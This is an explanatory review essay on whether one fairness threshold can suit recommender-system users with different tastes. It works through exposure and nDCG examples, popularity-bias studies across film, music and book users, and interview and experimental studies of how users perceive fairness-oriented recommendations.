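# Individual tolerance for unfairness in recommender systems: can one fairness threshold serve users with different tastes?

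## What does it mean to tolerate an unfair recommendation?

A recommender system is software that selects, from a large catalogue, the few items a particular person seems most likely to want, such as songs, films, news articles, job openings or small loans to fund. Users depend on these selections to find what they like, and the artists, sellers, authors and borrowers behind the items depend on them to reach those users. Researchers have proposed many rules to make such systems fairer. Many of these rules treat all users alike, for example by reserving a fixed share of every list for lesser-known artists. Critics of uniform rules argue that people differ in taste and in how much unfairness they accept, so one threshold cannot suit everybody. Their argument depends on what "tolerance" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

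### How a recommender builds a list

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes how a recommender system usually works. The system predicts a relevance score for each item and each user, sorts the items by score, and shows the user the top of the list, typically one to twenty items. The scores come from past behaviour, either explicit (ratings, likes) or implicit (clicks, purchases). Collaborative filtering, one of the most common methods, relies on the assumption that similar people like similar things, and scores an item for one user from the reactions of similar users.

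Re-ranking reorders a recommender's finished list to serve a further aim, such as fairness, without changing the scoring model. In *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, for instance, Liu and Burke (2018) had an ordinary recommender produce 100 candidates per user, then chose ten of them one at a time, adding a bonus to the score of any item whose provider was not yet on the new list. A re-ranker can only work with the candidates it receives. *FARE* (2026), a paper on recommending financial content, points out that if the earlier retrieval stage returns too few items from under-represented groups, no reordering will give those groups fair exposure.

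*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) divides the parties with a stake in the result into three groups: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply or stand behind the items, and the platform that brings them together. On the craft marketplace Etsy, these are shoppers, artisans and Etsy itself. Providers are the more passive party, since they have to wait for a suitable user to turn up. Provider fairness is fair treatment of the artisans in how often and how prominently shoppers see their goods. User fairness is fair treatment of the shoppers, for example in how well the lists match their tastes. Some settings, such as a job site, raise both questions, while others raise only one. On Kiva, a non-profit site where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs in poorer countries, Burke regards the lenders as donors who draw no direct benefit, and so sees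 a fairness question only on the borrowers' side.

### One list of ten songs

Suppose a music service recommends a ranked list of ten songs to a listener. The system predicts a score of 1.0 for the first song, 0.9 for the second, and so on down to 0.1 for the tenth. The first eight songs are by well-known artists, and the last two are by lesser-known artists.

Exposure is the attention an item can expect from its place in a list. It falls steeply near the top and more gently further down. *TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) models this by giving place r a weight of 1 / log₂(r + 1), so first place counts 1, third place 0.5 and ninth place about 0.30. A provider's exposure is the sum of these weights over all its items and all users' lists. On the single list here, the lesser-known artists hold 20% of the places but only 13% of the exposure.

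Tiny differences in score can produce large differences in exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. The average gap in relevance is only 0.03, but by the same discount formula the women get about 45% less exposure than the men (the paper reports 30%).

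Whether 13% is unfair depends on the standard. Wu and colleagues define two. Under uniform fairness, each provider's exposure is proportional to the number of items it offers; under quality-weighted fairness, it is proportional to the predicted scores of those items. *Guaranteeing Accuracy and Fairness under Fluctuating User Traffic* (2024) lists others, among them a minimum exposure that every provider must reach over some period. Suppose the music service adopts a simple uniform standard for the list, so that two songs out of ten should get 20% of the exposure. The list then falls seven percentage points short. A fairness threshold is the largest departure from the standard that the system allows. If the service sets it at three points, the re-ranker has to change the list, and moving the ninth song up to third place is enough.

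The move makes the list less useful to the listener. This loss is usually measured with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a list places relevant items near the top. It is the sum of each item's relevance multiplied by the weight of its place, divided by the same sum for the ideal order. Wu and colleagues take the system's original list as the ideal. For the ten songs, the original sum is about 3.00 and the new one 2.91, which gives an nDCG of 0.97. The usefulness that a user's list loses to a fairness rule is called the cost of fairness, here about 0.03.

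| Place of the promoted song | Exposure share of lesser-known artists | Shortfall from the 20% standard | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th (original list) | 13.0% | 7.0 points | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 17.4% | 2.6 points | 0.97 |
| 2nd | 20.2% | none | 0.94 |

The nDCG column is biased toward the original order. That order counts as perfect, so any real change to it lowers the score, even if the listener would have been delighted by the promoted song. Wu and colleagues admit that the original list may not match people's preferences exactly, but assume that it comes as close as possible. Rampisela notes a related weakness in evaluations that use recorded ratings, which usually count an item as irrelevant if the user never rated it.

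User fairness can have thresholds too. Wu and colleagues consider a provider rule fair to users if all users end up with the same nDCG, so that everyone bears an equal loss. *FairSort* (2024) adds a minimum nDCG for every user. With a minimum of 0.95, the service could move the song to third place but not to second, and the lesser-known artists would still get less than their full share. The same conflict appeared on a larger scale in the experiments of *FairRec* (2020), where raising the minimum exposure guaranteed to each producer reduced inequality among producers but made the lists less useful to customers on average.

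Popularity bias is a system's tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. It often occurs together with a shortfall in exposure, but the two are separate problems. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of four recommenders on a public set of about a million film ratings, in which 111 films, under 3% of the catalogue, received more than 20% of the ratings. Two of the recommenders took all their recommendations from those 111 films. One of these offers everyone the most popular films by design, and the other was a standard collaborative filter. The remaining two took more than 64% and 74% of their recommendations from the same group.

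Popularity bias has no settled definition. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found that some call any emphasis on popular items a bias, while others reserve the term for an exaggerated emphasis. They argue that recommending popular items is not unfair in itself, and becomes a bias only when it limits the system's value or harms someone with a stake in it. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) applies the term to individual users, counting recommendations as biased when they are more popular than the user's own baseline. By that test, whether the ten-song list is biased depends on the listener. If eight in ten songs that the listener plays come from well-known artists, the list matches the listener's taste, although the lesser-known artists still fall seven points short. If the listener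 plays the two kinds equally, the list is also too popular for the listener.

### Luo and colleagues' three tiers

The idea of sorting fairness problems by how much unfairness people will accept comes from *Algorithmic Fairness* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on unfair algorithms in general. The survey defines tolerance as "the degree to which variations in fairness outcomes are acceptable" and distinguishes three levels of it.

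The strictest level is zero tolerance, which the law imposes on discrimination by race, gender and other protected characteristics. The paper's examples include Amazon's recruitment system, which favoured male candidates. Limited tolerance rests on ethics and applies where no clear statute exists but social norms still restrain what an algorithm may do. Examples are recommendation algorithms that amplified false news during the 2016 US presidential election and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any instruction to collude. Flexible tolerance depends on personal perception, and most of the paper's discussion of recommender systems concerns this level.

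They put three kinds of problem in the personal tier. The first is restricted access to information, through echo chambers, in which like-minded people keep hearing the same ideas, and filter bubbles, in which the system narrows what a person sees. Their evidence includes a study of 174 Americans' news habits, in which 48% of participants got overwhelmingly left-leaning sources and 5% overwhelmingly right-leaning ones. The second is unfair ranking. Users attend mostly to the top places, and their clicks on the current model's rankings become training data for the next one, so an early advantage grows. The third is the neglect of long-tail items, which they define, following earlier work, as the items that together generate the lowest 20% of observations. The remedies in this tier are correspondingly mild. Researchers add more varied or unexpected items to the list, rather than trying to remove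 an influence altogether as they would with race or gender.

Luo and colleagues write that tolerance for algorithmic fairness is "highly individualized". The case for personal thresholds depends mainly on this claim, but they give no reference for it and run no study of their own, so any support must come from the works they cite nearby. For the related claim that the acceptability of popularity bias varies among users, they cite Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who divided film viewers into three equal groups by the share of popular films among those they had rated, then compared each group's recommendations with its history. They also cite Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, which also groups users by their interest in popular films. Both works show that people's tastes differ and that recommenders serve some tastes worse than others. Neither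 group of researchers asked anyone how much unfairness they would put up with, so the claim about tolerance may well be true, but on this evidence it is a hypothesis. Luo and colleagues also suggest, only as a possibility, that female users prioritise fairness more than male users.

The tiers also overlap more than the scheme implies. Klimashevskaia and colleagues mention a music recommender that mostly promotes artists who are already popular and so limits the chances of artists from an under-represented gender. Judged by its mechanism, this is a long-tail problem and belongs to personal perception. Judged by whom it disadvantages, it is close to the discrimination for which Luo and colleagues allow no tolerance at all. The personal tier is mixed in another way as well: a filter bubble harms the person inside it, whereas an unfair ranking can harm a merchant whom the user never meets. (Whether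 a user's easy-going attitude could excuse harm to the merchant is a moral question that the tiers do not settle.)

### Three things called tolerance

For the purpose of setting a threshold, a person's tolerance of unfairness is the largest departure from a stated fairness standard that they accept. The definition has to include the standard because a person may be relaxed about one standard and strict about another. A person also has a separate attitude toward unfairness on each of the two sides of a recommender.

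A person may tolerate unfairness to themselves or to providers. In the first case, the standard is user fairness, such as equal nDCG for all users, and a listener's tolerance is how much worse than other people's lists they are willing to let their own be. In the second case, the loss falls on the artists instead. A listener who accepts the original ten songs, knowing that lesser-known artists get 13% of the exposure where the standard calls for 20%, tolerates a departure of at least seven percentage points.

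Receptivity, a separate concept, is how readily a user accepts items added to a list for the sake of provider fairness. Much of the technical literature calls it tolerance. Liu and Burke write of "personalized user tolerance towards provider diversification", which they infer from how evenly a user's past ratings are spread over providers (an entropy measure). *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, describes their method as assuming that users differ in their tolerance of diversification. In *Who Pays?*, Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) call such users "receptive", which is clearer because a listener who accepts the added items may just like hearing new artists and not be putting up with anything unfair.

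Some papers also use "tolerance" to mean just taste. For example, *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses different degrees of "tolerance toward popular items" to mean how interested users are in popular items.

The distinction matters in practice because the two attitudes can call for opposite rules. Suppose two listeners receive the same ten songs, and a researcher describes both as highly tolerant. One is receptive and would gladly find the lesser-known song in second place, so the service can apply a strict provider rule that permits no shortfall, with little loss to the listener. The other is untroubled by unfairness to artists. If that attitude is to guide the threshold, it permits a looser rule, and the song can stay in ninth place. Liu and Burke's formula treats tolerance as receptiveness. It multiplies the bonus for providers not yet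 on the list by the user's tolerance score, so a higher score pushes neglected providers up. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, a higher tolerance makes a larger departure from fairness acceptable, so the system can leave those providers where they are. A designer who combined the score from one with the rule from the other would adjust the ranking in the wrong direction.

These attitudes also don't predict one another. A listener can find a promoted song dull but accept a list with an nDCG of 0.94 because they think the artist deserves the place. Another can enjoy unfamiliar music and not care how the service treats the people who make it. Willingness to accept a poor list can allow a stricter provider rule if the list is worse because it promotes neglected artists. It can equally allow popularity bias, which gives listeners with unusual tastes worse lists without helping lesser-known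 artists.

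## Why does one fairness threshold cost some users more than others?

The case against a single threshold can start from taste alone, whatever people feel about unfairness. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A uniform rule changes some users' lists more than others'.
2. A change of the same size costs some users more than others.
3. Therefore a uniform rule places unequal burdens on users.

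Farastu and colleagues treat an unequal cost of fairness as a problem of user fairness in its own right.

A fairness rule that burdens some users more than others is wrong only if the extra burden is large enough to matter, the providers' claim to exposure doesn't justify it, and another rule would do better without causing as much harm elsewhere. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) uses evidence that people benefit unequally from unfamiliar items to argue that systems should adjust the amount for each user. That may be good advice, but it also needs an argument about providers, who can lose exposure when a system shows a user fewer unfamiliar items.

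### Three users and one quota

Suppose a service reserves three of the ten places in every list for small providers. User A's list already has four such items, so the rule changes nothing. User B likes hits, and all ten of B's items come from large providers. Each has a predicted relevance of 0.9, for a total of 9.0. The rule replaces three of them with the best small-provider items available for B, which score 0.4 each, so the total falls by 17% to 7.5.

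B's loss depends on how many items the rule replaces and how much worse each replacement is. If the best small-provider items had scored 0.8 for B, B would have lost only 0.3, or about 3%, from the same three replacements.

In user C's history, 80% of the items come from small providers, but the system's list for C contains only three, or 30%. This meets the quota of three, so the rule leaves the list unchanged. The rule doesn't make C's list worse, but it also doesn't correct the recommender's popularity bias, which is C's real complaint. If the list had started with only one small-provider item, the quota would have helped C. B would like fewer small-provider items than the rule requires and C would like more, so no single quota can satisfy both.

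These losses are predictions, and B might feel a loss smaller than 1.5 or even enjoy the change. *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, 2024), a study of music listeners, found that less familiar recommendations can give people a sense of discovery and so raise their satisfaction.

Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, measured how unevenly such changes affect users. One measure uses the share of a user's original top items that remain after the change (70% for B), and the other uses the share of predicted relevance that remains (83% for B). For each, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is zero when every user has the same share. For A, B and C, the coefficients are about 7% and 4%, respectively.

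The test used 100,000 film ratings from about 1,000 people, each of whom received five recommendations. An algorithm replaced some top films with rarely recommended ones that scored above a minimum. The share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user rose from 1.6% to 60.5%. Inequality in surviving items rose from 0.2% to 20.1%, and inequality in surviving relevance rose from 0.01% to 3.6%. Some rise was inevitable, because users are equal by definition when they all keep their original lists. The gap between the two results shows that the replacements fell very unevenly on users, but that most of this unevenness made little difference to predicted relevance. Like nDCG measured against the original list, both measures count C as perfectly satisfied.

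Ayiku and colleagues looked for the point at which each user stops benefiting from more variety. They ran four ordinary recommenders on film ratings and music listening records, sorted the resulting lists by how varied they were, and checked how often a list contained the item the user chose next. A user's limit was the first level of variety at which this success rate stopped rising. On the film data, people with short histories tended to reach their limit early, while the limits of people with longer histories varied more. None of the recommenders applied a fairness rule. Also, when a person has only a few recorded choices, the success rate will often fail to rise at an early level by chance, so some of the apparent difference between users may come from how much data each one has.

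### Popularity bias by type of user

Researchers have found many users who resemble C. In 2019 Abdollahpouri and Burke analysed about a million ratings of some 3,900 films by 6,040 people. They called a film popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings, and ranked users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. The bottom fifth were "niche" users, who had rated mostly unpopular films. The top fifth were "blockbuster" users, whose histories were on average more than 85% popular films. The rest counted as "diverse". For each group, the researchers calculated what later work calls popularity lift:

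popularity lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

A lift of zero means that the recommendations are as popular as the films the group had rated. Niche users had the largest lift under every algorithm, although they had supplied the most ratings per person. Part of this result follows from the formula, because if everyone receives the same popular films, the group with the least popular history will show the largest proportional rise.

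Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis with 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm and 352,805 artists. They formed three groups of 1,000 according to how closely each person's listening matched that of all users combined. Popularity lift did not differ clearly between the groups, except under the recommender that gives everyone the same hits. But errors in predicting how much people would listen to an artist were largest for the least mainstream group under all four personalised methods. With the most accurate method, the average error on a 1,000-point scale was 38.5 for the least mainstream group, 37.3 for the most mainstream and 30.6 for the middle group. The middle group also had the longest listening histories, so the amount of data may matter as much as taste.

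A third study, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), found that about 83% of readers had at least 20% unpopular books in their histories. The share was about two-thirds for the film users and one-third for the music listeners, although the music figure reflects how Kowald and colleagues chose their sample. Popularity bias affected every group of readers, but by very different amounts. *Reproducing popularity bias in recommendation* (2024) reran all three studies because their results differed, and listed the data and the algorithms among the factors affecting the differences.

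*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together results for films, anime and music, with 1,000 users in each group. The table gives the figures for a recommender that relies on the reactions of similar users.

| | Low interest in popular items | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, films (scale 1–5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
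| Prediction error, anime (scale 1–10) | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Prediction error, music (scale 1–1,000) | 54.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Popularity lift, films | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Popularity lift, anime | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Popularity lift, music | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The users with the least interest in popular items always had the largest errors, but the gaps were small, at most 0.08 of a point for films. Popularity lift differed much more between groups, and in music the groups ranked in a different order. Kowald attributes the different ranking to repeated listening, since the measure counts each artist once, however often a person plays them.

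Commercial services may behave differently from research algorithms. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) tested Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music with simulated users. It found no evidence that any of the services was likely to recommend a group of users music more popular than what they already listened to. The strongest hint of such a bias was on YouTube Music, where the average popularity score for the least mainstream users rose from 52.8 in their histories to 58.0 in their recommendations, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

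It is also unclear whether recommendations are usually too popular. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) tested a recommender that predicts a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. They used two sets of film ratings, one set of beer reviews and one set of places people visited in Tokyo. On the film and beer data, the recommendations were on average slightly too obscure for the users. On the Tokyo data, their popularity already matched users' preferences well.

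The researchers then pushed everyone's recommendations away from popular items by the same amount, as strongly as they could without losing more than 10% of nDCG. The mismatch between the popularity of users' recommendations and that of their histories grew by 143% on the Tokyo data and by 106% on the smaller film set. When they set the direction and strength of the push for each user, the mismatch shrank by 4% to 16% across the four datasets. This is good evidence that a uniform intervention can make recommendations worse for many people, though the intervention concerned popularity and guaranteed nothing to providers. The uniform push did not increase the mismatch on the larger film set, where it reduced it by 10%, compared with 9% for the personal push.

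Poor recommendations could also drive people away. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports on about 410 million interactions and counts users as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those with mainly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mainly popular tastes. The comparison cannot show that recommendations made them leave, but if they did, a platform has a commercial reason to improve recommendations for users like C, and it may be able to do so without making them worse for B. According to *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025), giving more weight to very active users with niche tastes can both reduce popularity bias and improve performance.

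### When fairness to items is nearly free

Whether B has to lose anything depends on who else uses the platform. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) shows this with a model in which each user receives one item, chosen at random with probabilities the platform sets. The model is about fairness to items, which is the same as provider fairness if each provider offers one item.

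Let wᵢⱼ be the value of item j to user i, and ρᵢⱼ the probability that the platform recommends it to that user. The model assumes that the item benefits by the same amount as the user. The satisfaction of a user and the success of an item are then:

Uᵢ = Σⱼ ρᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / maxⱼ wᵢⱼ

Iⱼ = Σᵢ ρᵢⱼwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

Uᵢ compares what user i can expect with that user's favourite item. Iⱼ compares what item j receives with what it would receive if the platform recommended it to everyone. The platform makes the lowest Uᵢ as high as possible while keeping the lowest Iⱼ at least γ times the highest minimum it could achieve for items. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is a single fairness threshold for the whole platform. At γ = 0, all users get their favourites. The price of fairness is the proportion by which the worst-off user's satisfaction falls when γ rises from 0 to 1.

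Suppose there are two songs. Half the users value the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and the other half have the opposite tastes. The platform can give everyone their favourite, which also treats both songs as well as possible, so users lose nothing to fairness. If all users prefer the first song, full item fairness means recommending each song half the time. Every user can then expect 0.5 instead of 0.9, a 44% loss known as the price of fairness. Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for two types of user who rank any number of items in opposite orders. The price of fairness is lowest when the types are equally common, and rises as either becomes more common than the other.

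They conclude that platforms should apply item fairness to the whole population and not separately to sub-groups. A quota for every list instead treats each person as a separate market. Under the quota in the earlier example, small providers get ten of the thirty places, with four in A's list and three each in B's and C's. A platform-wide guarantee of the same ten places could put four in A's list, six in C's and none in B's. B would lose nothing, and C's list would be closer to C's history. This works because C wants the extra items. Otherwise, the platform would only be shifting the burden from B to C.

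New users can also lose more than others because the platform has to estimate their tastes. For a user with no history, a natural estimate is the average of everyone else's tastes. Suppose half the known users value three songs at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other half value them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The middle song is nobody's favourite, but item fairness requires the platform to recommend it to someone. A known user who gets it loses two-thirds of their best possible value. A new user's estimated values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so their apparent loss is only 40%. The optimisation therefore tends to send the middle song to new users, although their real tastes are as strong as anyone else's and they also lose two-thirds.

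A second theorem shows that without item fairness, the platform can limit the loss from its wrong estimates to half of the satisfaction the worst-off user could have had. With full item fairness, the loss can come arbitrarily close to all of it. Aiming to help the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because the platform applies that aim to estimated satisfaction. In the data, a new user with strong but unknown tastes looks the same as a user who likes everything equally.

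Greenwood and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice by building a recommender for arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. They estimated each author's interest in a new computer science paper from how similar its text was to the author's own earlier papers. These scores helped predict which papers the author later cited. They then drew samples of 200 papers and 500 authors and raised γ step by step.

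Item fairness worsened the worst-off reader's recommendations fairly little up to about 90% of its maximum, and much more beyond that. The loss was larger when all the authors in a sample had similar interests, as the theory predicts. The researchers then ignored the histories of 10% of the authors and assumed they had average tastes. Those authors got poor recommendations even without item fairness, and adding it did not, on average, increase the harm from the wrong estimates. The second theorem thus seems to describe a risk rather than the usual outcome. With two other definitions of fairness and smaller samples, though, wrong estimates did become more harmful as item fairness approached its maximum.

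Most recommenders show more than one item, and guaranteeing exposure to producers can reduce usefulness to users more when lists are longer. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, extended the model to lists of five and ten, using film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. With one item per user, the guarantee barely reduced usefulness. With ten, the strictest guarantee lowered average usefulness by 15% to 25%. Even if people have very different favourites, a longer list also includes items they like less, and the losses add up across the list.

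The single-item result may arise partly because the film data had fewer users (943) than films (1,680). If the test used all of them, one recommendation per user could not reach every film, so the highest possible minimum exposure was zero and even the strictest guarantee required nothing. The losses with longer lists do not depend on this shortage of users.

Seputis and colleagues also compared groups of users, such as people with similar tastes in film genres. When the platform aimed for the best average result, or the best result for the worst-off individual, the worst-off groups still received recommendations 20% to 40% less relevant than those of the best-off groups. When it aimed to limit the losses of the worst-off groups, the gap narrowed, other groups lost little, and producers kept the same guarantee. A platform can therefore narrow the gap between groups without giving anyone a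 personal fairness threshold.

### Can an equal rule still be fair?

A defender of the quota can reply that it treats everyone equally, has predictable effects and can be checked by anyone. The last point is strong, because auditing a quota requires only the lists and a record of which providers are small. Auditing personal thresholds also requires each user's data and the method that turned it into a threshold. A platform could use that complexity to cut exposure for small providers and attribute the decision to its users' preferences. Farastu and colleagues also point out that users may make their profiles look less flexible to shift the burden of fairness onto others. A quota on every list removes that incentive because it applies to all users regardless of their profiles.

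The appeal to equality is weaker because B and A give up very different amounts. Still, equal losses are not the only reasonable standard. Rampisela notes that some definitions of user fairness allow a platform to give better recommendations to paying users. A defender could also compare the quota to a speed limit, which burdens a driver in a hurry more than other drivers. The limit is not unfair to that driver, because it protects people who have a claim to safety. If small providers have a claim to be seen, B may have to accept somewhat worse song recommendations. The comparison is harder to accept if the list contains job openings and the rule removes the ones that suit B best.

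The speed-limit defence also assumes that the loss is necessary. If a platform-wide guarantee would give small providers the same ten places without harming B, B can fairly object that the loss achieves nothing. Such a guarantee is still a single rule that the platform can announce in advance, and providers can still predict their total exposure. It is harder to audit, because the inspector must add up exposure across all users' lists, but it does not require a tolerance score for any user.

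Another option is to set the same limit on every user's loss, as *FairSort* does with its minimum nDCG. If no list may lose more than 10% of its predicted relevance, B's list can take one small-provider item, which lowers predicted relevance by 5.6%, but not two, which would lower it by 11.1%. This protects B, but small providers get only one of the three places the quota would have given them in B's list. The rule also depends entirely on predicted relevance, so two people with the same scores as B would get the same protection, even if one resented the three unfamiliar songs and the other was glad to hear them.

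## What do studies of users show about differences in tolerance?

Since 2020, several teams have studied how people feel about changes made for fairness, either by asking them or by watching them choose. They found a good deal of disagreement, mostly about which items people like and what "fair" means. None of the teams measured the largest departure from a stated fairness standard that each person would accept. The nearest attempt is a 2025 study in which music listeners set fairness sliders for themselves.

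### What users say in interviews

Smith, Fiesler and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring User Opinions of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, interviewed 30 people, mostly college students, about familiar services such as Netflix and Amazon and about the lending site Kiva, to learn how users would balance personalised recommendations against fair treatment of providers. Nobody wanted to give up personalisation altogether, but people differed in how much of it they would give up for fairness. One participant, who had sold goods on Etsy and sympathised with other sellers, put provider fairness ahead of personalisation.

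The answers also depended on the service. Most participants wanted less personalisation as the risk to providers grew. One thought that bias in housing and job recommendations had larger consequences than bias in film or song recommendations. Another pointed out that if lenders on Kiva pass over a loan, somebody may go without clean water, whereas Amazon makes money either way. Participants also trusted the fairness goals of non-profit organisations more than those of companies, and accepted less personalisation from non-profits. The same person may therefore tolerate little unfairness on a lending site and a lot on a music service, so a tolerance score from one would be a poor guide to their tolerance on the other. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) makes the related point that a job recommender and a book recommender might use a similar fairness metric and still need very different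 goals.

These interviews show only roughly how people differ. Smith and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, and they didn't ask anyone how large a shortfall for providers would be acceptable. The Etsy seller is presumably less tolerant of unfairness than most, but the study has no figure for the seller's tolerance to compare with anyone else's.

*Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), an interview study from the same research group, starts from the observation that users often expect purely personalised recommendations. Fairness to providers may therefore be new to many of them. This makes it harder to set a threshold by asking users, because their first answers to an unfamiliar question may change once they have thought about it. The paper argues that a system with fairness goals has to explain them to its users. Smith and colleagues' participants also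 wanted explanations, but not ones meant to change their minds, and one feared that explanations could influence people's thinking without their noticing. Another suggested making fairness the default and letting users undo it.

### Do viewers avoid the films that a fairness rule adds?

Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment, reported in *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*. They recruited 500 people, 90% through a Brazilian book review site and the rest from local universities. Each participant rated at least seven films, received ten recommendations and picked one to watch in the future.

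The researchers divided the participants into six groups of about 83. One group got ordinary recommendations. Four groups got calibrated lists, which matched the participant's own ratings in their mix of popular and less popular films or of high-budget and low-budget films. Calibration replaced about two films in ten with what the researchers call "fairness items". Two of the calibrated groups also saw a message that the list might include some lesser-known films or some films with smaller budgets. The last group got ordinary recommendations below a message that mentioned both kinds of film.

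Fairness items made up about 21% of the calibrated lists, and between 18% and 21% of the participants in each group chose one, so participants picked these films about as often as the others. Among the 430 of 500 participants who completed the questionnaire and passed an attention check, ratings of recommendation quality did not differ detectably between groups.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to help lesser-known films, but it is an average. Because each participant chose only once, a rate of 20% could mean either that every viewer had a one-in-five chance of picking a fairness item or that a fifth of viewers always picked one and the rest never did. One rule would suit everyone in the first case but few viewers in the second.

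Participants in the experiment also had to give up little relevance for fairness. Calibration follows each person's own taste, so a viewer who rates only hits gets few obscure films. Of the films that the researchers displayed for rating, 70% were little-known and 30% were moderately popular, although participants could search for others. Their profiles may therefore have made lesser-known films look suitable. A user like B, for whom a quota makes recommendations much less relevant, would be hard to find in these data.

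The budget version also did little to get low-budget films chosen. Only six of the 32 fairness items its two groups chose were low-budget productions, whereas in the popularity groups, 26 of the 33 chosen fairness items came from the least popular category.

Alves and colleagues also asked whether the recommendations were "generally fair", on a scale from 1 to 7.

| List | Message | Average fairness rating | Standard deviation |
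|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 5.54 | 1.54 |
| Calibrated by budget | No | 5.53 | 1.41 |
| Calibrated by popularity | No | 5.97 | 1.02 |
| Calibrated by budget | Yes | 5.98 | 1.38 |
| Calibrated by popularity | Yes | 5.76 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 6.12 | 1.16 |

Participants gave the highest rating to the ordinary list with a message, which was no fairer to film-makers than the ordinary list without one. The two groups' ratings differed by about 0.42 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Calibration by popularity without a message also raised the rating, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. The message never used the word "fair", so participants seem to have connected it with fairness themselves and given the system undeserved credit.

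A high fairness rating is therefore weak evidence that a person has considered how a system treats providers and found it acceptable. If a platform used such ratings to measure tolerance, it could raise its users' measured tolerance by adding a sentence to the page.

Ratings varied within each group, with standard deviations typically of a point or more on the seven-point scale. But participants rated different films, and each gave only one rating, so some of the spread could come from the particular list, the person's mood, or how generously they use the scale.

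### Disagreement about what "fair" means

Alves and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words what makes a film recommender fair or unfair. Many could not say. The most common idea was that recommendations should match a person's preferences. Other participants wanted films from outside the major studios, or from Latin and Turkish cinema. One worried that people who mostly watch comedies would get only comedies, and several thought it unfair to recommend bad films.

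Music listeners also define fairness in different ways. *Perceptions of Fairness in Music Streaming* (Holm and Sørensen, 2026) reports on interviews with 36 streaming users from across Europe, conducted for the Fair MusE research project. One respondent wanted "a level playing field" in pay or recommendations. Another compared the business to a cake and thought that whoever makes it should get the biggest part. A third thought fairness depends on both personal experience and what society considers fair. Some suspected that better-funded artists paid to be recommended, and several wanted platforms to label paid promotion.

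These are real differences in what people consider fair, not in how much unfairness they will tolerate. A listener who thinks fairness means a good match with taste may see nothing unfair in the original ten-song list, and so have nothing to tolerate. A listener who wants artists to have an equal chance sees lesser-known artists fall seven points short and has to decide whether to accept the shortfall. Both may leave the list unchanged. If the service explained its standard and asked both how large a shortfall they would allow, they might give the same answer.

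Users who agree on a standard may still have different thresholds. When Alves and colleagues asked users directly whether it is fair to recommend less popular films "occasionally", the average answer was about 6.5 out of 7, and it was about the same for low-budget films. We can learn little about thresholds from this near-unanimous agreement, because one person may have taken "occasionally" to mean one film in ten and another four in ten.

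### What an average of zero can hide

Ungruh and colleagues had 40 Spotify users each judge three lists of 25 songs. For each list, the listener picked five songs they might add to their own playlists and then filled in a questionnaire. One list came from an ordinary recommender and contained no songs from the least popular category. A second was calibrated to the popularity of the music in the listener's profile, and on average 28% of its songs came from that category. A third gave extra places to little-known songs regardless of the listener's taste, which raised the share to 81%.

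Despite this large change, the researchers found no difference in average satisfaction with the recommendations, the chosen songs or the system. The type of list explained only about 0.5% of the variation in each measure.

The average difference would be zero if listeners didn't mind the obscure list, but also if half of them liked it one point better than the ordinary one and half liked it one point less. In the second case, a platform that looked only at the average would adopt a rule that made 20 of the 40 people less satisfied.

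Ungruh and colleagues give some reason to think that little-known songs prompted opposing reactions. Their unfamiliarity made the recommendations seem worse but also strengthened the sense of discovery, which can raise satisfaction. These effects may cancel out within each listener, leaving everybody roughly content, or some listeners may mostly miss the familiar songs while others mostly enjoy the discovery.

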